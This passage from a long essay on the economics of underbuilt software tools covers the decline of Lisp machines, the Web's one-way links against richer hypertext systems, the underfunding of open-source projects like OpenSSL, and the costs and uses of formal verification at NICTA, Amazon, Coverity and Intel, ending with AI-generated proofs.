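Lisp machines faced obstacles besides price. Xerox had been selling cheap ones since 1985. Its 1185 cost $9,995 and its 1186 cost $15,865, about as much as a Sun. Xerox moved the business into a separate company in 1988 and shut that company down a year later. Buyers may have found these low-end machines too weak, but a Lisp machine priced like a Sun also couldn't run most of the software that a Sun could.

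### Competition, lost demand or bad management

Weinreb mostly blames competition. Symbolics did well with programmers who bought its machines to write software, but it knew it also needed customers who would buy them to run other people's software. Only one firm, ICAD, wrote such software exclusively for Symbolics, a system for computer-aided design. Other firms had good reasons to stay away. Machines to run an application for 50 engineers would cost $1.8 million from Symbolics, even at the lowest 1988 price, but $700,000 from Sun, and the engineers could also use the Suns for other work. The shortage of applications kept sales low, which kept the price high and further discouraged application makers.

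Demand fell as well. Research grants from DARPA (formerly ARPA) had ultimately paid for many of the programmers' machines, and DARPA cut its funding in the late 1980s. Companies had also bought Lisp machines to build expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions using rules. Some worked very well. According to Phillips, one that helped American Express staff detect card fraud returned 45 to 67 percent a year. But Weinreb writes that academics and the industry had promised far too much, and that the backlash came around 1988.

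Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics' management. Almost everyone they interviewed had a different idea of what the company was for. Its researchers chose their own projects and valued clean design above cost and punctuality, so the 3600 came out about a year late and the next series about two years late. The company spent heavily on offices and furniture. Between 1986 and 1988, many potential customers wanted only its software but had to buy the machine to get it, and Symbolics did not fully switch to selling software until 1993. Its board also canceled a project with Intel that would have let finished Lisp programs run on cheap machines with the 386 chip.

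Weinreb calls the students' paper excellent and agrees with much of it. He adds that his colleagues believed their own dogma and treated anyone who questioned it as an outsider. But he thinks the students should have written DARPA where they repeatedly attribute sales to "Star Wars", the American missile defence programme. He also disputes that Symbolics neglected existing customers or never thought beyond researchers. He says that selling through companies that would add their own software was "practically a mantra", but that the plan only worked with ICAD. He also notes that the students don't ask why Apollo failed even though it made general-purpose workstations.

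Every large maker of Lisp machines gave up, and bad management can't explain why they all did. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, Xerox left the market in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped its line in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in January 1993. Texas Instruments could afford to lose money on the business for years and still found no reason to stay. A better-run Symbolics might have become a successful software company, but it would probably have stopped making computers sooner.

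The programmer Tim Bradshaw goes further in a 2025 blog post, where he argues that the special hardware was obsolete early, so the market didn't eliminate a great machine. Amoroso (2025) recommended the post to other Lisp users in *The lost cause of the Lisp machines*. Moon's test results support Bradshaw on speed, but they don't settle whether the whole system, which is what its users missed, was still better to work with.

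Symbolics did eventually try to put its technology inside other companies' computers. In 1988 it released the MacIvory, a board with its own processor that plugged into an Apple Macintosh, and a year later it announced a board for Sun computers. Buyers no longer had to pay for a custom case, disk and screen, but Symbolics still had to design the processor. It eventually stopped doing that too and used a fast general-purpose chip, the DEC Alpha. Weinreb thought these changes came too late and that Symbolics chose the wrong partners.

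### "Worse is better"

Richard Gabriel ran Lucid, the company that made the Lisp system in Moon's 68020 test. In 1990 he gave a talk that tried to explain why Unix and C had spread so much further than Lisp. *The Rise of Worse is Better*, a widely circulated excerpt, contrasts two ways of designing software. Designers at MIT and Stanford aimed for "the right thing", which meant software that was correct, consistent, complete and simple to use, even if its code was complicated. Designers who followed what Gabriel called the New Jersey approach, after the home of Unix and C, gave up other qualities to keep the code simple.

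His example is a user who interrupts a program while the operating system is doing a long task for it, such as reading a file. In the MIT solution, the system backed out, saved its place and later restarted the task, so the program didn't have to handle the interruption. Early Unix sometimes just returned an error code, and the program had to try again. This kept Unix simple, but every careful programmer had to write an extra test for the error code.

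Gabriel argued that the simpler design would win in stages. Simple code is easy to move to new machines and runs well on small ones, and half of all computers are always smaller or slower than the median. A program that acceptably does half of what people want can therefore spread almost everywhere. People get used to its faults, and having so many users creates pressure to improve it until it does perhaps 90 percent of what they want. The complete system, by contrast, takes years to finish and then runs well only on the most sophisticated hardware.

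Gabriel pointed out that in 1987 Lisp compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, were about as good as C compilers, but that many more experts wanted to improve the C ones. This is the same small-market problem, with experts' attention in place of money. The Web, a deliberately partial version of hypertext, later spread in much the same way. But Gabriel thought that a half-finished first version still had to be basically right, and he didn't think C met that standard for AI software.

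Gabriel soon attacked his own argument under the pseudonym Bourbaki. In *Worse is Better is Worse*, he objects that nobody really designs by the New Jersey philosophy, and that Unix was the best system available for the computers it ran on. Those computers were popular because they were cheap. The VAX cost about a fifth as much as the PDP-10, the large computer that ran MIT's system, so buyers never made a direct choice between the two designs. Bourbaki also calls Gabriel's advice to release half of the right thing first "corrosive", because it teaches young designers to aim low.

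The point about cheap computers fits Lisp machines better than Gabriel's original argument does. By 1987 customers could run Common Lisp, one of Gabriel's examples of "the right thing", on a Symbolics or a Sun. Many chose the Sun, so they rejected the expensive computer but kept the elaborate language. Gabriel's argument is more helpful in explaining why Lisp itself later lost ground to C and C++ on the same workstations, though the collapse of interest in expert systems probably also contributed.

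Gabriel never settled the question. In *Is Worse Really Better?*, a 1992 reply to Bourbaki, he restated the case in evolutionary terms, saying that a system that occupies a large territory early has an advantage over later rivals. He expected C++ to win for that reason and found the prospect "chilling". For a conference panel in 2000, he wrote two papers that contradicted each other. *Back to the Future: Is Worse (Still) Better?* complains that products for large audiences have to appeal to what everyone has in common, which drives out quality. *Back to the Future: Worse (Still) is Better!* defends languages like C because they let programmers control small details, and says that Lisp's large ready-made parts are better suited to prototypes.

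### Superseded hardware, surviving ideas

Lisp machines were superseded by a cheaper rival that could then do most of the same work, and every company that had tried to sell them gave up. Under the test for underbuilding, a new $20 million processor for 1,000 buyers would have been worth designing only if each buyer gained more than $20,000 from using it instead of a Sun running Lisp, or if other people gained enough to make up the difference. By the late 1980s, few buyers acted as though they would gain that much.

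Moon wanted programs to fail in an obvious way when something unexpected happened, instead of quietly giving a wrong answer. That benefits a program's users even if they never see a Lisp machine. C lets a program write past the end of an array, which the 3600 would have caught. In 1988 the Morris worm used a mistake of this kind to get into some Unix machines. So the switch to C and Unix created risks for other people that workstation buyers had little reason to consider. But avoiding those risks did not take special hardware, since a Lisp program on a Sun could do the same checks in software if its programmer left them on. So if anything was underbuilt, it was safe software for ordinary computers.

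Much of that software came later. Java and C# manage memory automatically and check array limits while a program runs, and Weinreb says Lisp was a huge influence on Java and, through it, on C#. Patrick Dussud, who was the leading Lisp expert at Texas Instruments, later directed the Microsoft technology that runs C# programs. Weinreb also says Lisp helped object-oriented programming, which organises a program around units that combine data with the code that works on it, gain acceptance. Symbolics' linked on-screen manuals worked much like later web pages. Tags also survived in a small way in Sun's SPARC processors, which had an instruction that added two numbers and checked two tag bits on each.

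The ability to repair a running program survived mainly among Lisp users. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe ran Common Lisp, and Gabriel writes that controllers on Earth could debug and patch its code while it was in space. Symbolics' programming environment still worked in the late 1990s, when Phillips reported that an ordinary DEC Alpha could emulate the old hardware at about the hardware's original top speed.

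Weinreb later joined ITA Software to write an airline reservation system in Common Lisp, with what he believed was almost certainly the largest team of Common Lisp programmers in the world. He wrote that the team's programming tools were "OK", but that he wished he had a Lisp machine again. This suggests that later tools never fully replaced the old environment for its most skilled users. But if even the largest team could manage with tools that were merely OK, it would be hard to show that rebuilding the rest of the old environment was worth the cost.

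## Hypertext, network effects and free copying

A shared hypertext system, in which people follow links between documents, is of little use until other people have added documents to it, whereas a Lisp machine was useful to its owner even if nobody else in the building had one. The World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau developed at the CERN physics laboratory, attracted far more documents and readers than any earlier hypertext system, even though it lacked several features that hypertext researchers considered essential.

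### What the earlier systems offered

Suppose a historian links a sentence in her essay to a colleague's article. On the Web, she puts the article's address in her own page, and only her readers see the link. With a two-way link, the colleague's readers see it too and can follow it back to her essay.

Some hypertext systems kept links in a separate database instead of inside the documents, so readers could switch between sets of links for the same material. *Web Links as User Artefacts* gives the example of a university department where students choose links for tutorials and staff choose links for research. If someone moved an article, the software could find every link to it and correct the address, so the links didn't break. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", also wanted quotations to stay connected to their sources, so that readers could go from a quoted passage to the original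 document and read it in context.

Nelson planned all of this for Xanadu, which he began in the 1960s. According to *The Electronic Labyrinth*, he announced in 1974 that it would be ready by 1976, and in 1987 that it would be ready in 1988. Autodesk, which makes the design program AutoCAD, bought the firm developing Xanadu in 1988 and supported it until 1992. Project Xanadu lists two major designs from the period up to 1992, neither of which became a product. In *The Curse of Xanadu*, Wolf (1995) called it the longest-running vaporware project in the history of computing. Vaporware is software that people keep announcing but never deliver.

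Brown University's Intermedia worked, and students used it in their courses. It gave all the programs on a computer a common way to share links, so users could link documents made in different programs. A large IBM grant funded the institute that built it, according to Are.na's *Hyperland, Intermedia, and the Web That Never Was*. But Intermedia ran on A/UX, Apple's version of Unix, which few people had. According to *I.R.I.S*, CERN's notes on the institute, its 20 staff depended on outside grants, and the money had run out by April 1991.

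Hermann Maurer's team at Graz University of Technology in Austria started Hyper-G as a research project in 1989. In *The Hyper-G Information System*, Schmaranz describes two-way links stored in a database separate from the documents. According to Old VCR (2025), Hyper-G servers also notified one another of changes to keep their references consistent, and could bring in material from the Web. *Vision and Reality of Hypertext and Graphical User Interfaces* dates Hyper-G's public arrival to 1995, when the Web was growing too fast for a rival to catch up. The commercial version was called HyperWave.

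Apple funded HyperCard, which came out in 1987 and was written by Apple programmer Bill Atkinson. Users made "cards" that each filled a fixed area of the screen, and linked them with buttons. The Computer History Museum credits HyperCard with bringing hypertext to the mass market, though only as a single-user program. The museum also says Atkinson didn't directly know the work of the 1960s hypertext pioneers. Apple stopped selling HyperCard in 2004.

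None of these systems brought all four features to many users. HyperCard, the only one with a mass audience, had one-way links like the Web's.

### Why a two-way link needs two owners

To make a one-way link from page A to page B, A's author writes B's address into A. B's owner doesn't have to agree, run special software or even know about it. A two-way link also changes what readers of B see, so a record of it has to be stored on B's side. CERN's *Where should one store links?*, an early design note for the Web, points out that this generally means changing data in "two different domains of protection", so two owners have to let the same software write to their files. If 10,000 sites link to B, its server must keep 10,000 records and notify all of those sites when B moves.

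A separate database didn't solve the problem. A link to a particular paragraph needs a marker for that paragraph, and the database has to be updated whenever someone edits the document. This works only if everybody uses editing software that supports links. Berners-Lee and his colleagues could not rewrite every program at CERN, where people used everything from simple text terminals to graphical workstations. W3C's *Some early ideas for HTML* explains that they kept the page format and the network protocol very simple so that the Web would work on all these machines.

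Berners-Lee knew what the Web would lose by giving up two-way links. His earlier program, Enquire, had them, and *Topology* lists their advantages. An author usually thinks of a link in one direction, but a reader may want to follow it in the other. A document's owner can also see which links will break if the document moves or disappears. Berners-Lee considered letting authors make one-way links and having a program collect the reverse links later. Search engines eventually did this on a huge scale, though mainly to rank pages, and someone reading a Web page still can't normally see what links to it.

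Because the Web allowed broken links, anyone could add, reorganise or remove a site without permission. The drawback was that readers could click on a link and get an error message. A site owner who moves a page has little reason to repair links on other people's sites, because the repair benefits others and nobody pays the owner to do it.

The engineer John Gilmore thinks Berners-Lee gave up two-way links too soon. When a reader follows a link from page A to page B, the browser can send A's address to B's server in the misspelled "Referer" field. *The Internet runs on Proposed Standards* (Gilmore, 2022) argues that B's server could have used this address to create a link back to A without a central database. This method would have missed links that nobody had followed yet, and it would not have alerted A's site when B moved. But it would have restored some two-way linking without requiring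 site owners to agree on anything in advance.

### How a simpler system gets ahead

In the test for underbuilding, a user's yearly gain from the tool, *v*, doesn't depend on how many other people use it. But in a shared hypertext system, *v* grows with the number of users, *n*, because each new user is another reader to write for and may add pages to read. Economists call this a network effect.

Suppose that an elaborate hypertext system is worth 10 cents to each user for every other user, over the whole time they use it, and costs $600 to buy and learn. A simple system is worth only 4 cents per other user but costs $20. Each starts with 1,000 users. A newcomer would get $100 of value from the elaborate system, which is less than it costs, so they don't join. They would get $40 of value from the simple system for $20, so they join that one, which makes it slightly more attractive to the next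 person.

When the simple system has 100,000 users, a newcomer gains $4,000, or $3,980 after the cost of joining. If those users had all chosen the elaborate system, a newcomer would gain $10,000, or $9,400 after costs. Everyone would be better off if they all switched together, but no one gains by switching alone. The elaborate system would need 45,800 users before a newcomer preferred it.

Subsidizing the better system costs far less before the simple system exists. Suppose a sponsor starts then and covers each newcomer's loss. The first newcomer needs $500, each later one needs less than the last, and at 6,000 users the system can grow without help. The total subsidy is about $1.25 million. Once the simple system has 100,000 users, the same approach costs about $100 million. The real sums are unknown, and the example exaggerates the effect because nobody values every stranger's pages equally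 and people can use two systems at once.

The Web's designers also made it useful before it had many users by connecting it to older systems through gateways. MacManus's *1991* describes how Berners-Lee persuaded a colleague to put CERN's phone book on the Web. Late in 1991, Berners-Lee visited Paul Jones, who helped to lead a network research group at the University of North Carolina. In *The Story Behind the WWW Hypertext 91 Demo Page and UNC*, Jones remembers using a Web page to search a database in the next room. His request went to Switzerland and back, and the results went to Switzerland for formatting before they reached his screen, but nobody had to rewrite the database for the Web.

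The Web had other advantages besides network effects. It was free, and any sympathetic system administrator could install it. The Computer History Museum notes that beginners could use it within minutes, whereas NLS took much longer to learn. These advantages brought in the early users who made the network worth joining, so it is hard to say how much they and network effects each contributed to the Web's success.

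### The hypertext researchers' verdict

In December 1991 Berners-Lee and Cailliau took the Web to Hypertext '91, a research conference in San Antonio, Texas. The conference had rejected their paper but let them demonstrate the software at a table, with no internet connection. Noyes (2013) writes that the hypertext community was unimpressed and that the Web looked rather simple. Lynda Hardman, a researcher from Amsterdam, saw six of the 21 demonstrations, including the Web. She gave it three sentences in a section on fliers in *Hypertext '91 Trip Report* (Hardman, 1992).

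Jones had already heard detailed objections from an expert at a nearby computer science department. The expert said that links had to run both ways and complained that Web servers did not communicate with each other. He also concluded that the software had no value because Berners-Lee was giving it away. His own group had a rival system and "a strong licensing partner".

The researchers knew that their systems were not selling. In a keynote talk, Frank Halasz asked why hypertext wasn't "selling like hotcakes" and said that the field was too driven by technology and did not know its markets. Hardman reports that a panel on research and the marketplace could give no example of hypertext saving time or money. There was demand for elaborate systems, though. Boeing engineers presented a long list of requirements, including private links for particular groups and controls on who could change what.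 Halasz said that building a usable system for 10,000 documents was a challenge for the future. The Web soon held more documents than that, but it had few of the features on Boeing's list.

The argument continued after the Web took off. In September 1994 Frank Kappe of the Hyper-G team gave a seminar at CERN called "Hyper-G: Better than WWW". Carpenter (2016), in *The Rise and Fall of the Gopher Protocol*, recalls Berners-Lee arguing in public that nobody could deploy two-way links and consistency checks at large scale. Carpenter thinks Berners-Lee was obviously right. The Web's growth shows that one-way links were enough to attract users, but nobody ran Hyper-G at that scale, so its limits remain unknown. The researchers correctly predicted that links would break, but they also expected people to wait for a system that prevented this, and people adopted the Web instead.

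Intermedia is the best candidate for an underbuilt tool among these systems, because it worked and had users when its funding ran out. Its developers saw that they needed other companies' support and urged several computer manufacturers to adopt common designs for hypermedia. Another grant would have maintained the software but would not have given A/UX more users. Xanadu is a weaker candidate. Autodesk funded it for four years without getting a product, so lack of money was probably not its main problem.

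### Ideas that anyone can copy

Network effects help explain why a better hypertext system could fail to displace the Web, but not why companies so seldom pay to invent new interfaces. In *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (2019), Andy Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen blame the public-goods problem: new interface ideas cost a lot to find and little to copy. They point to Sketch, a design program whose makers reproduced many of the best features of Adobe's products, and to Figma, which then took customers from both Sketch and Adobe. Neither newcomer had to pay for Adobe's years of research.

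Suppose finding a new interface idea costs $6 million and turning it into a finished program costs $4 million more. A rival who copies the idea spends only the $4 million. Competition can then push the price down until sales barely cover that smaller sum, so the inventor recovers the $6 million only if it earned that money before the copy appeared.

Being first can therefore be enough if the money comes in quickly. Matuschak and Nielsen observe that many video games earn most of their revenue in the first few months, so game companies invest heavily in new interface ideas even though others soon copy them. But being first isn't always enough. The makers of the puzzle game *Threes* spent more than a year on it, clones and near-clones began to appear within days of its release, and one near-clone, *2048*, became far more popular. Being first helps expert tools less because people take longer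 to learn them, and sales may still be growing when the first copy arrives.

The effort of learning such tools also helps Adobe lock in its customers. People who have spent years on Photoshop are reluctant to start again, schools teach it, and employers build whole departments around Adobe's programs. Conor White-Sullivan, a founder of the note-taking company Roam Research, made this point to Matuschak, arguing that Figma had to be ten times better, in an area Adobe had neglected, to win a quarter of the market after 30 years. This protection gives a company more reason to spend on sales and training than on new ideas.

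Patents are supposed to solve the problem by giving an inventor a temporary monopoly. Matuschak and Nielsen think they do this badly for software, because a rival can usually copy the core of an idea and change enough to avoid the patent. In 2017 Adobe's head of intellectual property called the patent system "broken" and complained about firms that sue over vague claims. Adobe does much of its patenting to keep such firms from suing over similar ideas. Stronger patents would also have a drawback, because a tool for thought such as the number system would have done less good if someone had owned it.

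Hypertext fits only part of this argument. Nelson described his ideas in books that any company could read, and the basic idea of the link spread without earning him much. But free copying alone can't explain why two-way links didn't spread too, since companies could have copied that idea as well. A better explanation is that a two-way link needs two owners to cooperate.

### Too little money or too few people

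Matuschak doubts that money alone would produce many more tools of this kind. In a note on funding, he writes that if he ran grants for tools for thought, he could not spend much, because too few people can credibly make progress. He adds in *Groups researching tools for thought need enough capacity to build prototypes* that a research group learns what is wrong with an idea only when people use it for serious work, and that academic labs usually can't build software good enough for that.

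In *Apps and programming*, a talk at MIT, Matuschak (2026) explains the shortage more fully. Inventing an interface takes imaginative design, deep knowledge of the users' field and fluent programming, and few people have all three. Programmers can produce working software without the other two skills, while a designer who can't program can only produce drawings. So programmers come to dominate interface design even when their ideas are not the best. People often tell Matuschak that the market is to blame because customers prefer familiar software. He replies that research conferences and hobbyist meetings are full of people who don't care about the market, and that their results are often underwhelming too.

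Matuschak offers Nelson as an example. Nelson could not program well enough to try out his own ideas, so he wrote books about them and spent decades seeking support. When other people built some of the ideas, Matuschak says, they were less powerful than Nelson had promised. However, Nelson's Xanadu project had capable programmers and a corporate owner, so the lesson is more about the years Nelson spent without using what he had designed.

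The effort needed to test an idea on serious users also matters. To test a new feature for Photoshop, a researcher may have to rebuild most of Photoshop first, because plug-ins can't change its main working area. Matuschak describes the same problem with several experimental reading programs. One colours a paper's citations according to what the reader has already read, and another highlights the paper's goals and results, but nobody could use both features at once because each existed only in its own program. He built a prototype in which such features work together. He modelled it on CodeMirror, an open-source text editor made almost entirely of plug-ins.

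Coding agents, AI systems that write software from instructions, may ease the shortage. In 2025, Matuschak worked with two designers who could program only slowly. By the end of the year, they were regularly building prototypes of new interfaces and improving them over weeks. He estimates that he builds perhaps ten times as fast as before. These are one inventor's impressions of a team of three. Agents should also make copying easier, which would shorten the inventor's head start even further.

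The shortage of money and the shortage of people are hard to separate. In their 2019 essay, Matuschak and Nielsen said that ambitious people go elsewhere because companies can't profit from this work, so the shortage of people may partly result from the shortage of money. Video games support that view, since companies that could profit from new interfaces found people to design them. But inventors take years to train, so a sponsor who suddenly offered large grants would have to choose from the people available now.

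### What open-source developers collect

The value of interface ideas is hard to measure, but estimates for open-source software suggest that people whose work anyone can copy may create far more value than they could collect. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimate that companies would need to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now if open-source software did not exist (quoted in Willison, 2024). They also attribute 96 percent of the value to 5 percent of open-source developers.

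According to The Decoder, the researchers found out what companies use by combining a census of open-source code inside commercial products with data on the code that runs on company websites. Both datasets contain only software that companies already use, so the estimates can't show how much useful software goes unwritten.

OpenSSL shows what can happen when software gets little upkeep. Websites use this free package to encrypt traffic with their visitors. In April 2014 researchers disclosed a flaw in it called Heartbleed. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim it was much longer, and get back whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

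MIT Technology Review's *Where's the next Heartbleed bug lurking?* reports that OpenSSL had 11 developers, many of them volunteers, and that its foundation had only one full-time employee. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

In a statement reproduced in *Economics of free software* (2014), Steve Marquess, who looked after OpenSSL's finances, explains that its foundation sold support contracts and consulting. Its revenue had never exceeded $1 million in a year. WFIT's *Who should pay to keep the Internet's locks secure?* (2014) adds that the corporate contracts paid for work that particular companies wanted. Very little money went to the upkeep that protected everyone.

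Marquess thought OpenSSL needed at least six people working on it full time. If each cost $150,000 a year, six would cost $900,000, which the large companies that relied on OpenSSL could easily have shared. A bigger team might still have missed Heartbleed. The flaw had been in the code for about two years before it was found, although anyone could read the code, including engineers at those companies.

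About 200 users sent donations soon after the flaw became public. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, used money from companies to pay for a security audit and two full-time developers for three years, according to OpenSSL (2023). By 2023 paid contributors were writing most of the code, which OpenSSL (2023) found by checking a year of changes against its records of each author's employer. ACM Queue warned after Heartbleed that many other open-source projects still had no such support.

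## Formal verification and benefits that are hard to see

Formal verification could have ruled out Heartbleed. It lets a programmer prove that a program never reads past the end of a message, whatever message an attacker sends. Researchers were building tools for this in the 1970s, but when Heartbleed was disclosed in 2014, hardly any everyday software came with such a proof. *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* (Wayne, 2019) still described the people who work on these methods as a few tiny groups.

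### A proof about a tiny program

For example, a function can compute the absolute value of a whole number *x* by returning −*x* if *x* is below zero and *x* otherwise. Its specification requires that the result is never negative and that it equals either *x* or −*x*.

A verification tool turns the program and its specification into proof obligations, statements that must all be true if the program meets the specification. One obligation here is that if *x* is below zero, −*x* is not negative. This holds for ordinary whole numbers, but a computer that stores *x* in 32 bits can only represent numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Negating the lowest number gives 2,147,483,648, which is too large to fit, and on most computers it wraps around to −2,147,483,648. The obligation is false for that one input, so the checker rejects any attempted proof.

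The programmer can fix this by adding a rule to the specification that the lowest number may not be passed to the function. The checker then accepts the function, but the programmer has to prove that the rest of the program obeys the new rule. A million random tests would have had about a 1 in 4,300 chance of catching the mistake.

Proof assistants, such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, check every step of a proof they are given. They can handle almost any property, but until recently a skilled person had to find the proof. Some other verifiers, such as the one for the Dafny language, find much of the proof themselves. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that users still often have to add hints, such as a fact that stays true each time a loop repeats, and that most developers have never learned the logic this requires.

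Users of a model checker describe a design as a set of possible states and the steps between them, and the software searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. They don't write a proof. They often check a small version of the design, with perhaps three servers instead of three thousand, to keep the search finite.

A static analyser reads a program's code without running it and looks for likely mistakes, such as a lock the program takes and never releases. The user needs no specification and very little training. Even the best result is weaker than a full proof because it covers only certain kinds of mistake. Many commercial analysers just report as many mistakes as they can find.

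### Who gains when nothing goes wrong

Suppose a company makes software for hospital pumps. Formally verifying the software would cost $3 million and cut the chance of a serious failure over the product's life from 10 percent to 1 percent. A failure would cost the company $10 million, and hospitals and patients another $90 million. On average, verification would prevent $9 million in losses, three times what it costs. But only $900,000 of those losses would fall on the company, so it would lose $2.1 million on verification unless its customers paid extra.

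The hospitals have good reason to pay extra, but they can't easily tell which product is safer. Nine times out of ten, the unproved software would never fail seriously either. A rival can skip the proof, advertise the same reliability and charge less. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market. Buyers who can't judge a car will pay only what an average one is worth, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

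Any buyer can rerun the checker on a machine-checked proof, but this only confirms that the program matches its specification. The buyer still has to read the specification to learn what the seller has promised, and few buyers can do that.

### The price of a proof

The most famous verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other software can do. In 2009, a team at NICTA, a research centre with Australian government funding, proved that the kernel's C code matches its specification. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and 20.5 to prove correct, with about nine of the 20.5 spent on general tools and libraries. The team expected a second kernel of this kind to take eight person-years, including the proof, which is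 twice the standard estimate for an ordinary kernel of that size.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most came from typing errors, misreadings of the specification and incomplete updates, but Klein and colleagues note that even simple slips were often enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

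The whole effort cost about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, compares this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification, which would come to $8.7 million and give less assurance. So a proof could save money for a manufacturer that needed certified software anyway. Most companies don't need certification, so their alternative is an ordinary kernel. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) estimates that a comparable unverified kernel cost a half to a third as much.

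Changes also took more work. The team designed and wrote one small new feature in a day, then spent up to a week adjusting the proof. Another change touched less than 5 percent of the code but took a person-year to reverify, because it broke assumptions that the proof used throughout the kernel. But Klein and colleagues report that the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. The kernel's owner benefits from this, though the saved work is hard to put in a budget.

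### Checking designs at Amazon

Amazon's engineers found they could use formal methods with less work by checking their designs instead of their code. Since 2011, some of them have described parts of Amazon's cloud services in TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, and run a model checker on those descriptions. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), an account by engineers who took part, covers ten large systems and seven teams. New users, from junior to senior engineers, got useful results within two to three weeks.

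One of the systems was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had already tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found that the database could lose data after a certain sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug. Another engineer used TLA+ on an algorithm with a bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds, and then found that the team's planned fix didn't work.

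Even so, engineers inside the company were hard to persuade. They had almost no spare time, and many believed that formal methods were impractical, so the method's advocates initially avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof" and called their presentation "Debugging Designs". Brooker (2022), one of the advocates, recalls that some colleagues didn't think subtle bugs could be beaten, while others had not yet suffered enough from them to want help. By 2023, according to a presentation by Amazon Web Services (2023), the company's code repositories held more than 100 TLA+ models, which is real but modest use for a company with tens of thousands of programmers.

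The engineers most often asked how they could know that the finished code matched the verified design, and the answer was that they couldn't. TLA+ also gave them no practical way to predict some serious breakdowns that involve no mistake in the logic. For example, a brief slowdown can lead customers' computers to repeat their requests, which slows the service further. But Amazon could see the benefits. The model checker showed engineers the exact steps that led to a failure, and it gave them the confidence to try speed improvements they would not otherwise have dared to make.

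### Why Coverity weakened its product

Coverity sold a static analyser, which gave customers a list of bugs they could look at. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010), the company turned a research tool into a product in 2002 and had about 700 customers by the end of 2009. Chou (2011) reports more than 1,100 customers and over 190 employees by mid-2011. This was a good business, but to build it the company had to remove some of the tool's most advanced parts.

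To make a sale, Coverity usually sent an engineer to run the tool on the customer's code and present the results a few hours later. Programmers tended to dismiss any report they didn't understand as a false alarm. One wrongly insisted that the C standard allows a program to write one place past the end of an array. Coverity therefore abandoned some analyses that produced reports that were hard to understand. For many years it also stopped looking for concurrency errors, which appear only when parts of a program run in an unlucky order, because they were too hard to explain to many users, even though they were not too hard to find. Amazon's engineers were using TLA+ to look for closely related mistakes in their designs.

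The analysis that removed false alarms became far more sophisticated than the research version, because users never had to understand it. Bessey and colleagues found that people began to ignore the tool when more than about 30 percent of its reports were false or seemed false.

Customers seldom noticed bugs the tool missed, unless they had planted some or were still angry about a recent one. Some disliked improvements. At one company, an early version reported about 2,400 errors and the staff fixed half of them. An upgrade then reported 3,600, and the manager was furious that his team's progress had vanished. Other customers avoided the problem by never upgrading.

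Some of these customers may have had little to gain from the tool. Haldar's *Bug finding and static analysis in the real world* summarises a study at Google in which very few of the bugs found by a similar tool were serious or caused trouble in live services. Code review, tests and gradual releases had already caught most of the dangerous ones. In a company with such safeguards, a static analyser mainly finds mistakes earlier.

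### Chips after the Pentium bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor in Virginia, discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. The chip looked up digits of the answer in a table, and a few entries were missing. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.3337 instead of 1.3338. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace any faulty chip on request and took a $475 million charge, about 150 times the cost of writing and verifying seL4.

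Chip makers then invested much more in proof. AMD obtained a machine-checked proof of the division method in its competing K5 chip in 1995, and by the late 2000s Intel was using proofs in place of much of its usual testing for the arithmetic units of its Core i7. Engineers at DEC and Compaq used TLA+ to check how the processors in their Alpha computers kept shared data consistent. Proof wasn't new to the industry. The British company Inmos had used formal methods on a floating-point unit in the 1980s. Chips were also becoming harder to test, so the Pentium bug probably sped up a change that had already begun.

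Several things made a proof more attractive for a chip than for most software. Anyone with a spreadsheet could see that a Pentium was faulty, and Intel couldn't fix the chip's lookup table with a download. One proof covers every copy of a chip, and division has a short, exact specification that nobody disputes.

Verification also requires a new proof for every program, a cost that the test for underbuilding leaves out. If this cost is *C*, a company adopts the tool only when *vT* > *L* + *p* + *C*. At Amazon, *L* and *C* each amounted to weeks of work, and *v* was high because Amazon runs the services it designs and suffers when they lose data. Intel's *C* was high, but the recall had shown that one mistake could cost Intel itself hundreds of millions of dollars. Coverity's customers had a low *L* and almost no *C*, but they got a much weaker guarantee.

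Most software companies had little reason to pay for full proofs. Their licences usually disclaim liability and they can fix a fault with an update, so *v* was low and much of the benefit went to outsiders (*E*).

### Proofs by AI

AI has sharply reduced *C*. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make things up. The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Less than a year later, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had taken 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof has 13 million lines and uses Lean, a proof assistant that a donor-funded non-profit develops.

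In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the same approach to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see if it crashes.

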